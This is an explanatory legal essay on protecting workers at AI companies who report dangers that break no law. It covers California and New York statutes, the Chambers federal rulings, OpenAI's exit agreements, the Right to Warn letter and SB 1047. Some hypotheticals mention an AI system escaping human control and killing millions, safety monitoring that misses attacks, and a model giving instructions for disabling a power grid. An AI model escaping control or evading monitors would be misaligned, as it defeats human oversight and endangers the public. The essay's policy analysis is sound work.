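# Protecting disclosures of AI danger when no law has been broken

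## Why ordinary whistleblower law misses dangers that break no law

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization, usually their employer. US federal and state statutes forbid employers to punish whistleblowers in many circumstances, but most of the statutes that cover private companies protect a report only if it concerns a breach of law. In a heavily regulated industry such as aviation, this condition excludes few reports of danger, because most dangerous conduct there is illegal. AI developers work under far fewer rules, and some of what alarms their staff is dangerous but legal.

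Three bills were written to protect people who report AI dangers that break no law. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. California's SB 53 became law in 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is before Congress.

### Employment at will and retaliation

An American employer does not ordinarily need a reason to dismiss someone. Under the doctrine of employment at will, an employer can end an open-ended job that has no written contract "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all", and the employee can quit just as freely. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) traces the doctrine to the second half of the nineteenth century. Every state except Montana presumes that a job is at will, according to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*, while most other countries require cause for dismissal.

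Whistleblower statutes keep this rule but forbid employers to dismiss people for particular reasons. An unfair or even spiteful dismissal can still be lawful, and the dismissed person wins only by showing that the employer acted for a forbidden reason. In a whistleblower case, that reason is a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law bars the employer from punishing someone for making. Such punishment is called retaliation. Dismissal is the most obvious form, and CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for California lawyers, also lists demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work.

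A whistleblower statute must specify who may report (employees only, or also contractors and former staff), what they may report, how well founded their belief must be, whom they may tell, and what they must show to link their punishment to the report. That link is often hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

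A whistleblower's claim over a warning about AI can fail before anyone argues about the employer's motive, because the statute doesn't cover the danger reported.

### The violation requirement in California

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, call California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. The statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code (FindLaw, text as of January 2025), covers employees in every industry. They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and they are protected even if making such reports is part of their job. But a violation requirement limits this protection to employees who have "reasonable cause to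 believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

Jurors in these cases work from a standard text, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), which divides a claim into its parts. The plaintiff has to prove that:

- the defendant was her employer;
- she disclosed information to one of the permitted recipients, or the employer believed that she had or might;
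- she had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation;
- the employer dismissed her or took some other adverse action;
- the disclosure contributed to that decision;
- she suffered harm, and the employer's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Under an optional passage in the instruction, an employee who discloses policies that she thinks are "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like" has no protection unless she reasonably believed that they broke a statute, rule or regulation.

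Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco AI company learns that the company will release its next model without a safety test it ran on earlier ones. The test checks whether users can talk the model into planning a cyberattack. No law requires the test, and the company has never publicly promised to run it. (A promise would matter because SB 53 now binds the largest developers to their own published safety frameworks.) She tells her manager and then writes to the state attorney general. The company fires her and admits that her reports were the reason.

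She is an employee, she went to permitted recipients, she lost her job, and nobody disputes the cause. But she has no grounds for thinking that someone broke a law, so her claim under section 1102.5 fails before a court considers how dangerous the release was. Refusing to work on the release would not have helped her either, because the section protects a refusal only where taking part would actually result in a violation. Under the Judicial Council's notes, the judge decides whether it would.

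In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007), the California Court of Appeal ruled against a teacher who had reported a danger that broke no law. James Carter had told his school's athletic director that the football coach had advised a student to take a weight-gain supplement. The student had been in the hospital with kidney trouble. Carter later moved to another district, where the coach's wife was interim principal, and that district declined to renew his probationary post. A jury found that his report was a motivating reason for the decision and awarded him $1,185,258. The appeal court reversed the verdict because the supplement was lawful, no law barred coaches from recommending it, and Carter had made his report because a student was hurt, not because he thought anyone had broken a law. The judges allowed that the district's decision "may have been arbitrary, misguided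 and petty", but found it legal.

Carter had sued mainly under a separate doctrine, the public-policy exception to employment at will, which lets a dismissed worker recover if the dismissal offends an established policy of the state. Judges created the exception, and by Muhl's count 43 states recognized it in October 2000. In principle it could cover dangers that no legislature has addressed, but California's courts accept only policies based on a constitutional provision, a statute or, since the California Supreme Court's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), a regulation that carries out a statute. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and objected when his employer shipped some that, by his account, had failed inspection. His claim survived because the court could base it on federal aviation safety regulations. An AI engineer with an equally serious worry may have no such regulation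 to cite, which would leave her in Carter's position.

An employee can meet the violation requirement without being right about the law. Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, reports a December 2025 decision in favor of a worker who had accused his employer of breaking the Equal Pay Act. He had misread the act, which covers only pay gaps based on sex, race or ethnicity, but a reasonable mistake was enough. The employee also doesn't have to name a particular law when reporting. These rulings help people who suspect illegality, but not the engineer, who understands the law well enough to know that the release is legal. They give her an odd incentive to look for a half-plausible legal theory even though she has a clear account of a danger.

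Judges have had reasons for limiting protection to reports of illegal conduct. The California Supreme Court wanted employers to have fair notice of which dismissals could make them liable, and it did not want courts making policy in the legislature's place. Another California court, which the Carter judges quoted, feared "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'" arising from ordinary workplace disagreements. Those are fair worries, and a company must be able to overrule an engineer about a test, but they weigh less where the law has not caught up with the technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and the courts were still settling the status of its successors in 2005.

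Another way to narrow the gap is to write more rules for AI, since employees can then report violations of those rules. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology came close to making this argument at a Senate hearing in September 2024, where she said that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with other rules" (quoted in Broad-Cavanagh, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*). The alternative is danger-based protection, which covers reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law.

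Other existing laws protect few of these disclosures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of publicly traded companies who report fraud and breaches of securities rules. As Broad-Cavanagh explained in 2024, it therefore left out privately held companies such as OpenAI, and even at a listed company a safety concern would count only if it amounted to something like misleading investors about a model. Federal employees and railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions, and New York gives private-sector workers a version of this protection, but these laws do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

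### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

The gap mainly concerned employment lawyers until May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's exit documents for departing staff. The documents barred former employees from ever criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the ban would have covered even criticism based on publicly known facts.

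Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, refused to sign the company's terms. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing, and he disclosed his refusal on the online forum LessWrong. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's reversal to press coverage and say that the law offered Kokotajlo "scant protection".

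Unlike the engineer, he was not fired for a report; the pressure on him came from a contract. But the violation requirement applies here too. Section 1102.5 also forbids employers to adopt any rule or policy that stops employees from reporting, but on its face that ban covers only reports of violations, not a gag on discussing lawful dangers. Bullock and Arnold think a company might well lose if it tried to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. They add that the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to keep people quiet, and that OpenAI's promise left every other AI company free to write similar terms.

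On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six of them, four still at OpenAI, signed anonymously, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking. They called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried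 them were "not yet regulated".

They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bars risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
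- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. They asked companies to make voluntary commitments and did not call for a statute. Their "risk-related" concerns ranged from the entrenchment of existing inequalities to human extinction, and they set no threshold. To turn the phrase into law, a legislature would have to decide how grave and how likely a risk must be before an employer loses the right to fire someone for talking about it.

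That September, William Saunders, one of the signatories, attached the letter to his Senate testimony. Saunders (2024) told the senators he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that its leaders would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on their own.

### Three attempts at a definition

Under each of the three texts, people may report a specified danger even when no one has broken a law. The wording below follows Broad-Cavanagh's summary for SB 1047, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research group LawAI for SB 53, and Bullock and Arnold for the federal bill. SB 1047 used "critical harm" to mean the mass-casualty or very costly harms it aimed to prevent. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion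 in property damage.

| Text | Date | Status | Danger that a person may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never became law | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Introduced May 2025 | Still a bill in August 2026 | A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security |

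The federal text now has more than one route through Congress. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" predates these proposals. It comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have been interpreting it for decades.

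## What "substantial and specific danger" has meant in court

Congress put the phrase into federal employment law in 1978, in a clause now found at 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(8). Lawyers usually call the clause the Whistleblower Protection Act, after the 1989 law that amended the section. The clause forbids federal managers to punish an employee for disclosing information that she reasonably believes is evidence of a breach of law, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Because danger is a separate ground, a federal employee can win without showing that anyone broke the law.

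The protection doesn't cover staff of the FBI, the CIA and other intelligence agencies, and it doesn't let anyone publish information that a statute or a national-security order keeps secret. Disagreement with a lawful policy decision counts as a "disclosure" only if the employee reasonably believes she is revealing one of the listed wrongs or dangers. Federal employees are, though, better protected against secrecy agreements than OpenAI's departing staff were in 2024. No agency may enforce a nondisclosure agreement that stops an employee from telling Congress or an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger, and every nondisclosure agreement must include a notice that it leaves those rights intact.

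The section does not define the phrase. The Senate committee that reported on the bill in 1978 gave two examples. It said the law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment. The Federal Circuit discussed both examples in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the first of two appeal rulings about a police chief who had complained about her budget.

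### The Park Police chief

In February 2002 Teresa Chambers became chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols national parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. The following year the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. In November 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter that she had too few officers and that the public was less safe as a result. On December 2, the day the article appeared, she made similar points in an email to a congressional staff member. That evening her supervisor ordered her to get approval before giving any more interviews. Three days later he put her on leave, and on December 17 he proposed dismissing her on six charges. The Department of the Interior dismissed her in July 2004.

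She objected to a lawful budget decision and to the effects she thought it would have on public safety, so her warning did not depend on anyone having broken a law.

Chambers appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. An administrative judge held that she had made no protected disclosure, and in 2006 the Board agreed, with one member dissenting. The majority treated her statements as a policy disagreement, which they considered protected only if no reasonable person would defend the policy. In February 2008 the Federal Circuit, the court that reviews the Board's decisions, ruled that the Board had used the wrong test, one that applies to claims of gross mismanagement. Danger is a separate ground, and a person who disputes a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it. The court found the mistake understandable,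 because every police budget trades some risks against others, so any such decision "could potentially be said to create a risk to public safety".

An AI company that fired someone for objecting to a release would probably argue, as the Board did, that reasonable people can disagree about how much testing is enough. If courts applied the 2008 ruling to a private-sector law with the same wording, that argument alone would not defeat a claim about danger.

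### Likelihood, timing and gravity

Having separated danger from mismanagement, the Federal Circuit set out what makes a danger substantial and specific enough:

- **Likelihood.** If harm could come about only "under speculative or improbable conditions", the disclosure should get no protection.
- **Timing.** A harm likely to occur now or soon counts for much more than one likely to appear only in the distant future.
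- **Gravity.** This is the nature of the harm and its potential consequences.

The court tied likelihood and timing to the word "specific", and gravity to the word "substantial". OPM, the federal government's personnel office, uses the same division in a training slide for managers. The court did not assign weights to the factors or explain how to combine them.

It also repeated two older rulings that sound stricter. In *Sazinski* (1997), the Board refused to protect disclosure of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involved no particular person, place or thing. In *Herman* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify. Taken literally, *Herman* would exclude most warnings, since they are usually about harm that hasn't happened yet. The 2008 factors are milder because they treat the timing of a harm as a matter of degree.

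Judge Mayer, dissenting in part, agreed that danger and mismanagement were separate grounds but thought Chambers should lose anyway. He compared her with the winner of *Braga* (1992), a body armor designer who had warned that the mines soldiers faced far exceeded the threat he had been told to design for. That danger was real and direct, but in Mayer's view Chambers feared only "unnamed, unidentified, hypothetical criminal actors".

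The case went back to the Board, whose two sitting members upheld the dismissal in 2009 but disagreed about the reasons. One thought some of her statements deserved protection, and the other thought none did. The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) then held that one sentence in the newspaper article was protected. In it, Chambers had said that traffic accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The judges reasoned that accidents are a serious danger and that she had named both a consequence and its cause. They did not need to speculate about likelihood, because the accidents had already happened. They also gave weight to her expertise in public safety, which made her belief about the cause reasonable.

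They then reviewed earlier cases and found that successful employees had shown either actual past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". *Braga* was one such case. In another, a worker reported that sandblasting at an Air Force site had made him cough up blood and was exposing his colleagues to similar hazards. In a third, a man said that residue from missile blasts was toxic and had already given him sinus infections and irritated skin. In *Johnston* (2008), an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without suitable training. *Johnston* and the missile case established only that the complaints were detailed enough for the Board to hear, which requires less than winning.

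### Which of her statements counted

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board assessed each of the remaining statements Chambers had made to the reporter and the congressional staffer. Few whistleblower rulings show more clearly what counts as a substantial and specific danger, because the speaker, the employer and the underlying worry are the same throughout. In the table, the rulings on traffic accidents and the budget request are the Federal Circuit's from 2010, and the others are the Board's.

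| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents had risen on a parkway that often had two officers instead of four | Yes | A serious harm with a stated cause, and it had already occurred |
| With officers diverted to guard monuments, residents complained that drug dealers were taking over smaller parks | Yes | A specific consequence that had already occurred |
| With two officers on another parkway, police had "had to turn our backs on drunk drivers" | Yes | An existing danger to other drivers and to pedestrians |
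| Many officers were working 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | No example of tiredness endangering the public |
| Her "greatest fear" was that a visitor or employee would come to harm, or that police would "miss a key thing" at a monument | No | Vague, with no facts to support it |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely" cause loss of life or the destruction of a national monument | No | Too speculative |
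| She had asked for $8 million more for the following year | No | A budget figure, not a statement about safety |

The Board protected some of her general remarks, but only where they summed up something concrete. It protected her statement that "there's not enough of us to go around to protect those green spaces anymore" because she had also described the drug dealing. It protected her remark that people on the parkways were "in jeopardy" because of what she had written about drunk drivers. The Board did not protect her similar remark that the parks were "in jeopardy," because nothing else in the email supported it.

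The ruling on drunk drivers is probably the most useful of these to someone who works on a hazardous technology. Chambers reported that officers were letting suspected drunk drivers go. She did not report a crash, but the Board still treated the practice as a danger that had "already occurred". On that reasoning, an employee can report a dangerous practice that is under way without waiting for someone to be hurt.

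The Board found that the department would not have acted against Chambers if she had not made her protected statements, and ordered it to cancel her removal. She returned to the job on January 31, 2011, six and a half years after she lost it (Department of the Interior, *Secretary Salazar Swears in Teresa Chambers as U.S. Park Police Chief*, 2011).

### New York extends the phrase to private employers

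New York's legislature used the same phrase in 1984, in section 740 of the state's Labor Law, but there it narrowed protection instead of widening it. The version in force until January 2022, printed in Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021), protected an employee who disclosed a violation of law only if the violation was health care fraud or created "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Disclosing a danger that broke no law was not protected. According to DLA Piper's *New York substantially expands employee whistleblower protection* (2022), the employee also had to prove that a violation had actually occurred. An employee who made a reasonable mistake about the law was therefore unprotected in New York, though she would have been protected in California.

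Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on October 28, 2021 (Proskauer, *New York’s Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded*, 2021), and it took effect on January 26, 2022. Under the current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, an employee may report an activity, policy or practice of her employer that she reasonably believes either is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law applies to any employer with at least one employee. It also protects someone who objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it, even if the practice is legal.

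New York attaches a condition that federal employees do not face. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and must give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in five situations:

- the danger to the public is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or otherwise conceal the practice;
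- the practice could be expected to endanger a child's welfare;
- she reasonably believes that reporting internally would lead to physical harm to someone;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The disclosure clause covers reports to supervisors and to public bodies, which include legislatures, courts, government agencies, police and prosecutors. It does not mention newspapers. Chambers won largely because of what she had told a reporter, but a private employee in New York who did the same could not rely on that clause.

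If the engineer whose company skipped a cyberattack test before releasing its model worked in New York, her case would no longer fail just because the company broke no law. She told her manager before writing to the state attorney general, as the statute requires, though she must also have given the company reasonable time to respond. The dispute would instead be over whether she reasonably believed that the release posed a substantial and specific danger. Her claim would be weak on that point, because skipping the test leaves it unknown whether the model is dangerous. She would have a much stronger claim if she could report that an earlier version had helped a tester plan a workable attack on a hospital's network, and that nobody had checked whether the new version would do the same. This is an inference from the federal rulings, which New York's courts are free to reject when they interpret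 their own statute.

LawAI reads New York's law as covering significant harm to even one person. That reading is plausible because the statute sets no minimum number of victims, and the federal decisions on sandblasting and missile residue involved small groups of workers. An employer could still argue that a danger to one person is not a danger to the public.

It is less clear how many other states have anything similar. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws generally protect only reports of illegality, and they name New York as the only exception. LawAI, however, refers to laws of this kind in "other states, such as New York", which suggests that New York may not be the only one.

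### Is the phrase too vague to use?

A worker deciding whether to speak needs to know beforehand whether the law will protect her, and an employer needs to know whom it may dismiss. Critics of danger-based protection complain that neither can tell from an open phrase. The Chambers litigation supplies some evidence for this. An administrative judge, two Board members in 2006, another in 2009 and one appeal judge all thought Chambers's statements earned no protection. Other Board members and a later appeal panel read the same few sentences and disagreed. It took Chambers more than six years to find out whether she was protected.

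Part of that disagreement came from the Merit Systems Protection Board's use of the wrong test, but the split continued after the 2008 decision corrected that error. The later rulings added worked examples that are fairly consistent. Workers can follow them by describing a particular harm or dangerous practice, saying where it is happening and what is causing it, and tying any larger fear to those facts. Under the Board's approach, the same broad sentence can succeed or fail depending on whether supporting details accompany it. This gives employees some control over the outcome if they get advice before they write, but it helps less if they blurt out a worry in a meeting.

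The line is also no blurrier than others that courts routinely draw in employment cases. Courts rely on judgment and past examples to decide whether a belief was reasonable or whether a complaint led to a dismissal. Employers can see from these decisions that punishing someone for reporting drunk drivers invites legal trouble, while overruling a general plea for more resources does not. Cases in between will remain uncertain until courts issue more rulings, and the first private companies to litigate an AI case will face some of that uncertainty.

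Sayidali and colleagues answer the complaint by pointing out that the phrase is not new and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The rulings support them on the size of the harm. Drug dealing in small parks qualified, and so did sandblasting that made a man cough up blood. But the judges also required that the harm be likely and reasonably near, which would be hard to show for many warnings about AI. On this record, narrowness is a more serious objection to the phrase than vagueness, because the easiest reports to protect concern harm that has already begun, and a whistleblower may most want to speak earlier.

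### A harm that is unlikely, distant and very large

No judge or Board member in *Chambers* explained how the factors apply to a harm that is improbable and years away but would kill enormous numbers of people. Any answer has to be inferred from the wording of the factors and the results of past cases.

The wording is discouraging for employees who report unlikely catastrophes, because a danger has to be both substantial and specific. If courts consider gravity only when deciding whether a danger is substantial, and likelihood and timing only when deciding whether it is specific, then a higher death toll can't make up for a low probability. Suppose one employee reports a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people, and another reports a practice that will almost certainly kill two people this year. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 100 expected deaths for the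 first danger, about fifty times as many as for the second. Yet a judge who applied the two requirements separately would easily protect the second employee and might not protect the first, because the harm the first reported depends on "improbable conditions".

Courts could also read the test more generously. The Federal Circuit introduced its factors in 2010 with the words "among these", so the list is open, and a court could decide that the graver the harm, the less likely it needs to be. The Senate committee's example of the reactor engineer supports this. Serious nuclear accidents are rare, yet the committee did not ask her to show that one was probable. It was enough that she had identified an inadequate cooling system. The employee in *Johnston* had no accident to report either, and the policy she objected to was still a proposal. Like the body-armor designer, both could point to a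 particular safeguard that fell short and explain what was wrong with it, and the size of the possible disaster made the defect matter.

The ruling on Chambers's prediction about a monument leaves open whether the gravity of a harm can make up for its low probability. It may look like the closest precedent against this reading, because she raised a grave harm and lost, but she had written that the harm would "almost surely" happen. She gave no facts from which anyone could judge that prediction. The Board accepted that there might be a staffing level low enough to make such a forecast reasonable, but found nothing in her statements to suggest that she believed the force had reached it. The ruling is therefore evidence that gravity can't stand in for detail.

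The difference between those two questions could decide a case for someone at an AI company. If a researcher warns that some future system may escape human control and kill millions, a judge would probably find the harm remote in time, hard to estimate, and not tied to a "particular person, place, or thing." Several of the fears in the "Right to Warn" letter, including human extinction, are of this kind. If the researcher instead reports that the monitoring software on a model already in use missed a third of the attacks in last week's test, she has identified a defective safeguard, much as the reactor engineer did. She could still lose on timing if the serious harm depends on a more capable model that her company hasn't built yet.

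Employees can avoid some of this problem by describing the defect first and the catastrophe later in the memo, but not when a distant catastrophe is all they have to report. A legislature that wants to protect those warnings would do better to cover them expressly than to rely on judges to interpret the federal factors broadly. California's lawmakers tried to do that in 2024 with SB 1047, which defined the danger by the scale of the harm, but the governor vetoed the bill.

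## SB 1047: an unreasonable risk of critical harm

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate the companies that train the largest AI models. Whistleblower protections were a small part of the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as, broadly, one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not have released the model if doing so carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The whistleblower protections were in a proposed section 22607 of the state's Business and Professions Code.

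### Two kinds of protected report

Section 22607 would have forbidden developers of covered models, and their contractors, to prevent or punish certain disclosures to the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment laws. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that her information indicated one of two things:

- the developer was "out of compliance with the requirements of Section 22603", which held the rules on testing, shutdown and release;
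- an AI model "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm".

The second ground is danger-based protection, since it explicitly applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". It also extended to a model that was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one (roughly, a copy or lightly modified version), so an employee could have reported a small model that the bill's other duties did not reach. The official digest at the front of the bill mentions only covered models, but a court would have applied the section itself.

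But the employer still had to be a developer of a covered model or one of that developer's contractors. An employee of a startup that had never trained a model that large could not have used the section, however dangerous the startup's model was.

For covered models, the two grounds would often have overlapped, because releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would itself have been a violation. But the ban on release would not have stopped a company from training a dangerous model or running reasonable tests on it. A company could also have taken reasonable care over its safeguards and still ended up with a hazardous model on its servers. In those situations, an employee could have reported the danger without arguing that anyone had broken a rule.

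SB 1047 would probably have helped the San Francisco engineer whose company dropped a cyberattack test, and she might not have needed the danger ground. If the model was covered, the company would have had to assess before release whether it could cause critical harm, so skipping the test might have been a violation. If the model was smaller, she would have needed information pointing to a risk of critical harm, and a missing test result is weak evidence of that.

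She might not have been protected if she had gone to her manager first. Section 22607 protected disclosures to the two state officials and did not mention supervisors. Developers would have had to set up an anonymous internal channel, but only for reports of violations, misleading statements about the safety protocol, and known risks that the company had failed to disclose to employees. A warning that a lawful release was dangerous might not have fit any of these categories. If the company had fired her after she spoke to her manager but before she wrote to the attorney general, she would have had to argue that it fired her to prevent the letter. SB 1047 therefore gave employees a reason to bypass their supervisors, whom New York requires them to try first.

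The ban on preventing disclosures covered "terms and conditions of employment", so a company could not have used a confidentiality clause to keep an employee from writing to the attorney general. She would have had no similar right to tell the public. The attorney general or Labor Commissioner could have published her complaint, after removing confidential or dangerous details, if they thought publication served the public interest.

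### What counted as critical harm

The definition listed four kinds of harm that a model might cause or materially enable:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model either carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
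- other grave harms to public safety and security that are comparably severe.

The third entry also required the model's conduct to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. The same conduct by a human had to amount to a crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to soliciting or assisting such a crime. "Critical infrastructure" meant physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

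The bill excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. The second was harm done by other software, if the covered model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do it. The third was harm that did not result from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a covered model or derivative.

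The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", though SB 53 later set a number for deaths and injuries. The entry on weapons also had no dollar threshold, so a radiological attack that killed few people but left a city center unusable for years would have had to qualify under the last entry, as a harm of comparable severity.

The definition of critical harm also didn't match the whistleblower clause. The harm had to come from a covered model or a derivative, yet the clause protected reports about models that were neither. An employer would likely have argued that, under a literal reading, a smaller model could hardly pose a risk of critical harm. A court would probably have rejected that reading because it leaves the words about smaller models with almost no effect, but an employee could not have been sure of that.

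### Judging an unreasonable risk

"Materially enabling" covers cases where a person does the harm with a model's help. The bill does not define the phrase, but the exclusions suggest that the help has to make a real difference. A chatbot that repeats a page of a chemistry textbook would not qualify, but one that works out why an attacker's attempts to make a weapon keep failing might.

Earlier drafts instead covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on June 18, pointed out that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. It admitted that this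 was imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI. The final text dealt with much of that problem by not counting covered models as sources of public information. The word "materially" was also added late; the June text referred only to harms "caused or enabled" by a model.

"Unreasonable" is harder to interpret because the bill does not define it or set a probability above which a risk becomes unreasonable. Any powerful technology carries some risk, and the word is meant to separate the risks a company may take from those it should have reduced or avoided.

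Judges in negligence cases often make that distinction by comparing a risk with the cost of avoiding it. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A California court could have reasoned differently about SB 1047, but the formula helps explain why an employee might not need a figure for P, only grounds for thinking that it is greater than B divided by L. If a fix costs $10 million and the harm would be $500 million, the break-even probability is 2 percent. If the harm would be $50 billion, it falls to 0.02 percent, and a rough case that the danger is real may be enough.

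Suppose a tester finds that in three of fifty attempts a model gives working instructions for shutting down a regional power grid. She can't say how likely anyone is to use them, but she can find out whether the company followed its own protocol, whether anyone investigated her result, and perhaps whether rival developers block the same request. Under the bill, courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care were to consider similar facts: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. These considerations applied to the developer's duties, not to the whistleblower clause, but they would have given an employee a sensible outline for her letter.

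This approach suits unlikely catastrophes better than the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger" does. A judge can find a risk unreasonable despite its low probability if the harm would be grave enough, and the clause did not require the harm to be imminent. An employee who reported a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths could have asked what it would cost to reduce that risk. She would still have needed to identify a specific model, because the clause covered a model that "poses" a risk. A warning about systems that nobody has begun to build would probably have failed.

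But the danger ground would not have protected employees who reported smaller harms. Injuries to a few workers, like those in the federal sandblasting case, would have fallen far below SB 1047's threshold.

### How danger entered the bill

The bill went through twelve versions between February and September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The March version already had a whistleblower clause, but it protected only reports to the attorney general that a developer was out of compliance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on April 2, explained that the aim was to expose violations through "those closest to the actual development of these models". Requiring a violation made sense at that point because the clause was meant to help enforce the rest of the bill.

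On June 18, two weeks after the "Right to Warn" letter, the clause still covered only disclosures of non-compliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with three paragraphs from the letter and noted Wiener's promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the whistleblower protections. The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on July 2 (date from CalMatters' *SB 1047*). By the time the legislature passed the bill in late August, the clause also covered disclosures of an unreasonable risk of critical harm and included the Labor Commissioner as a second recipient.

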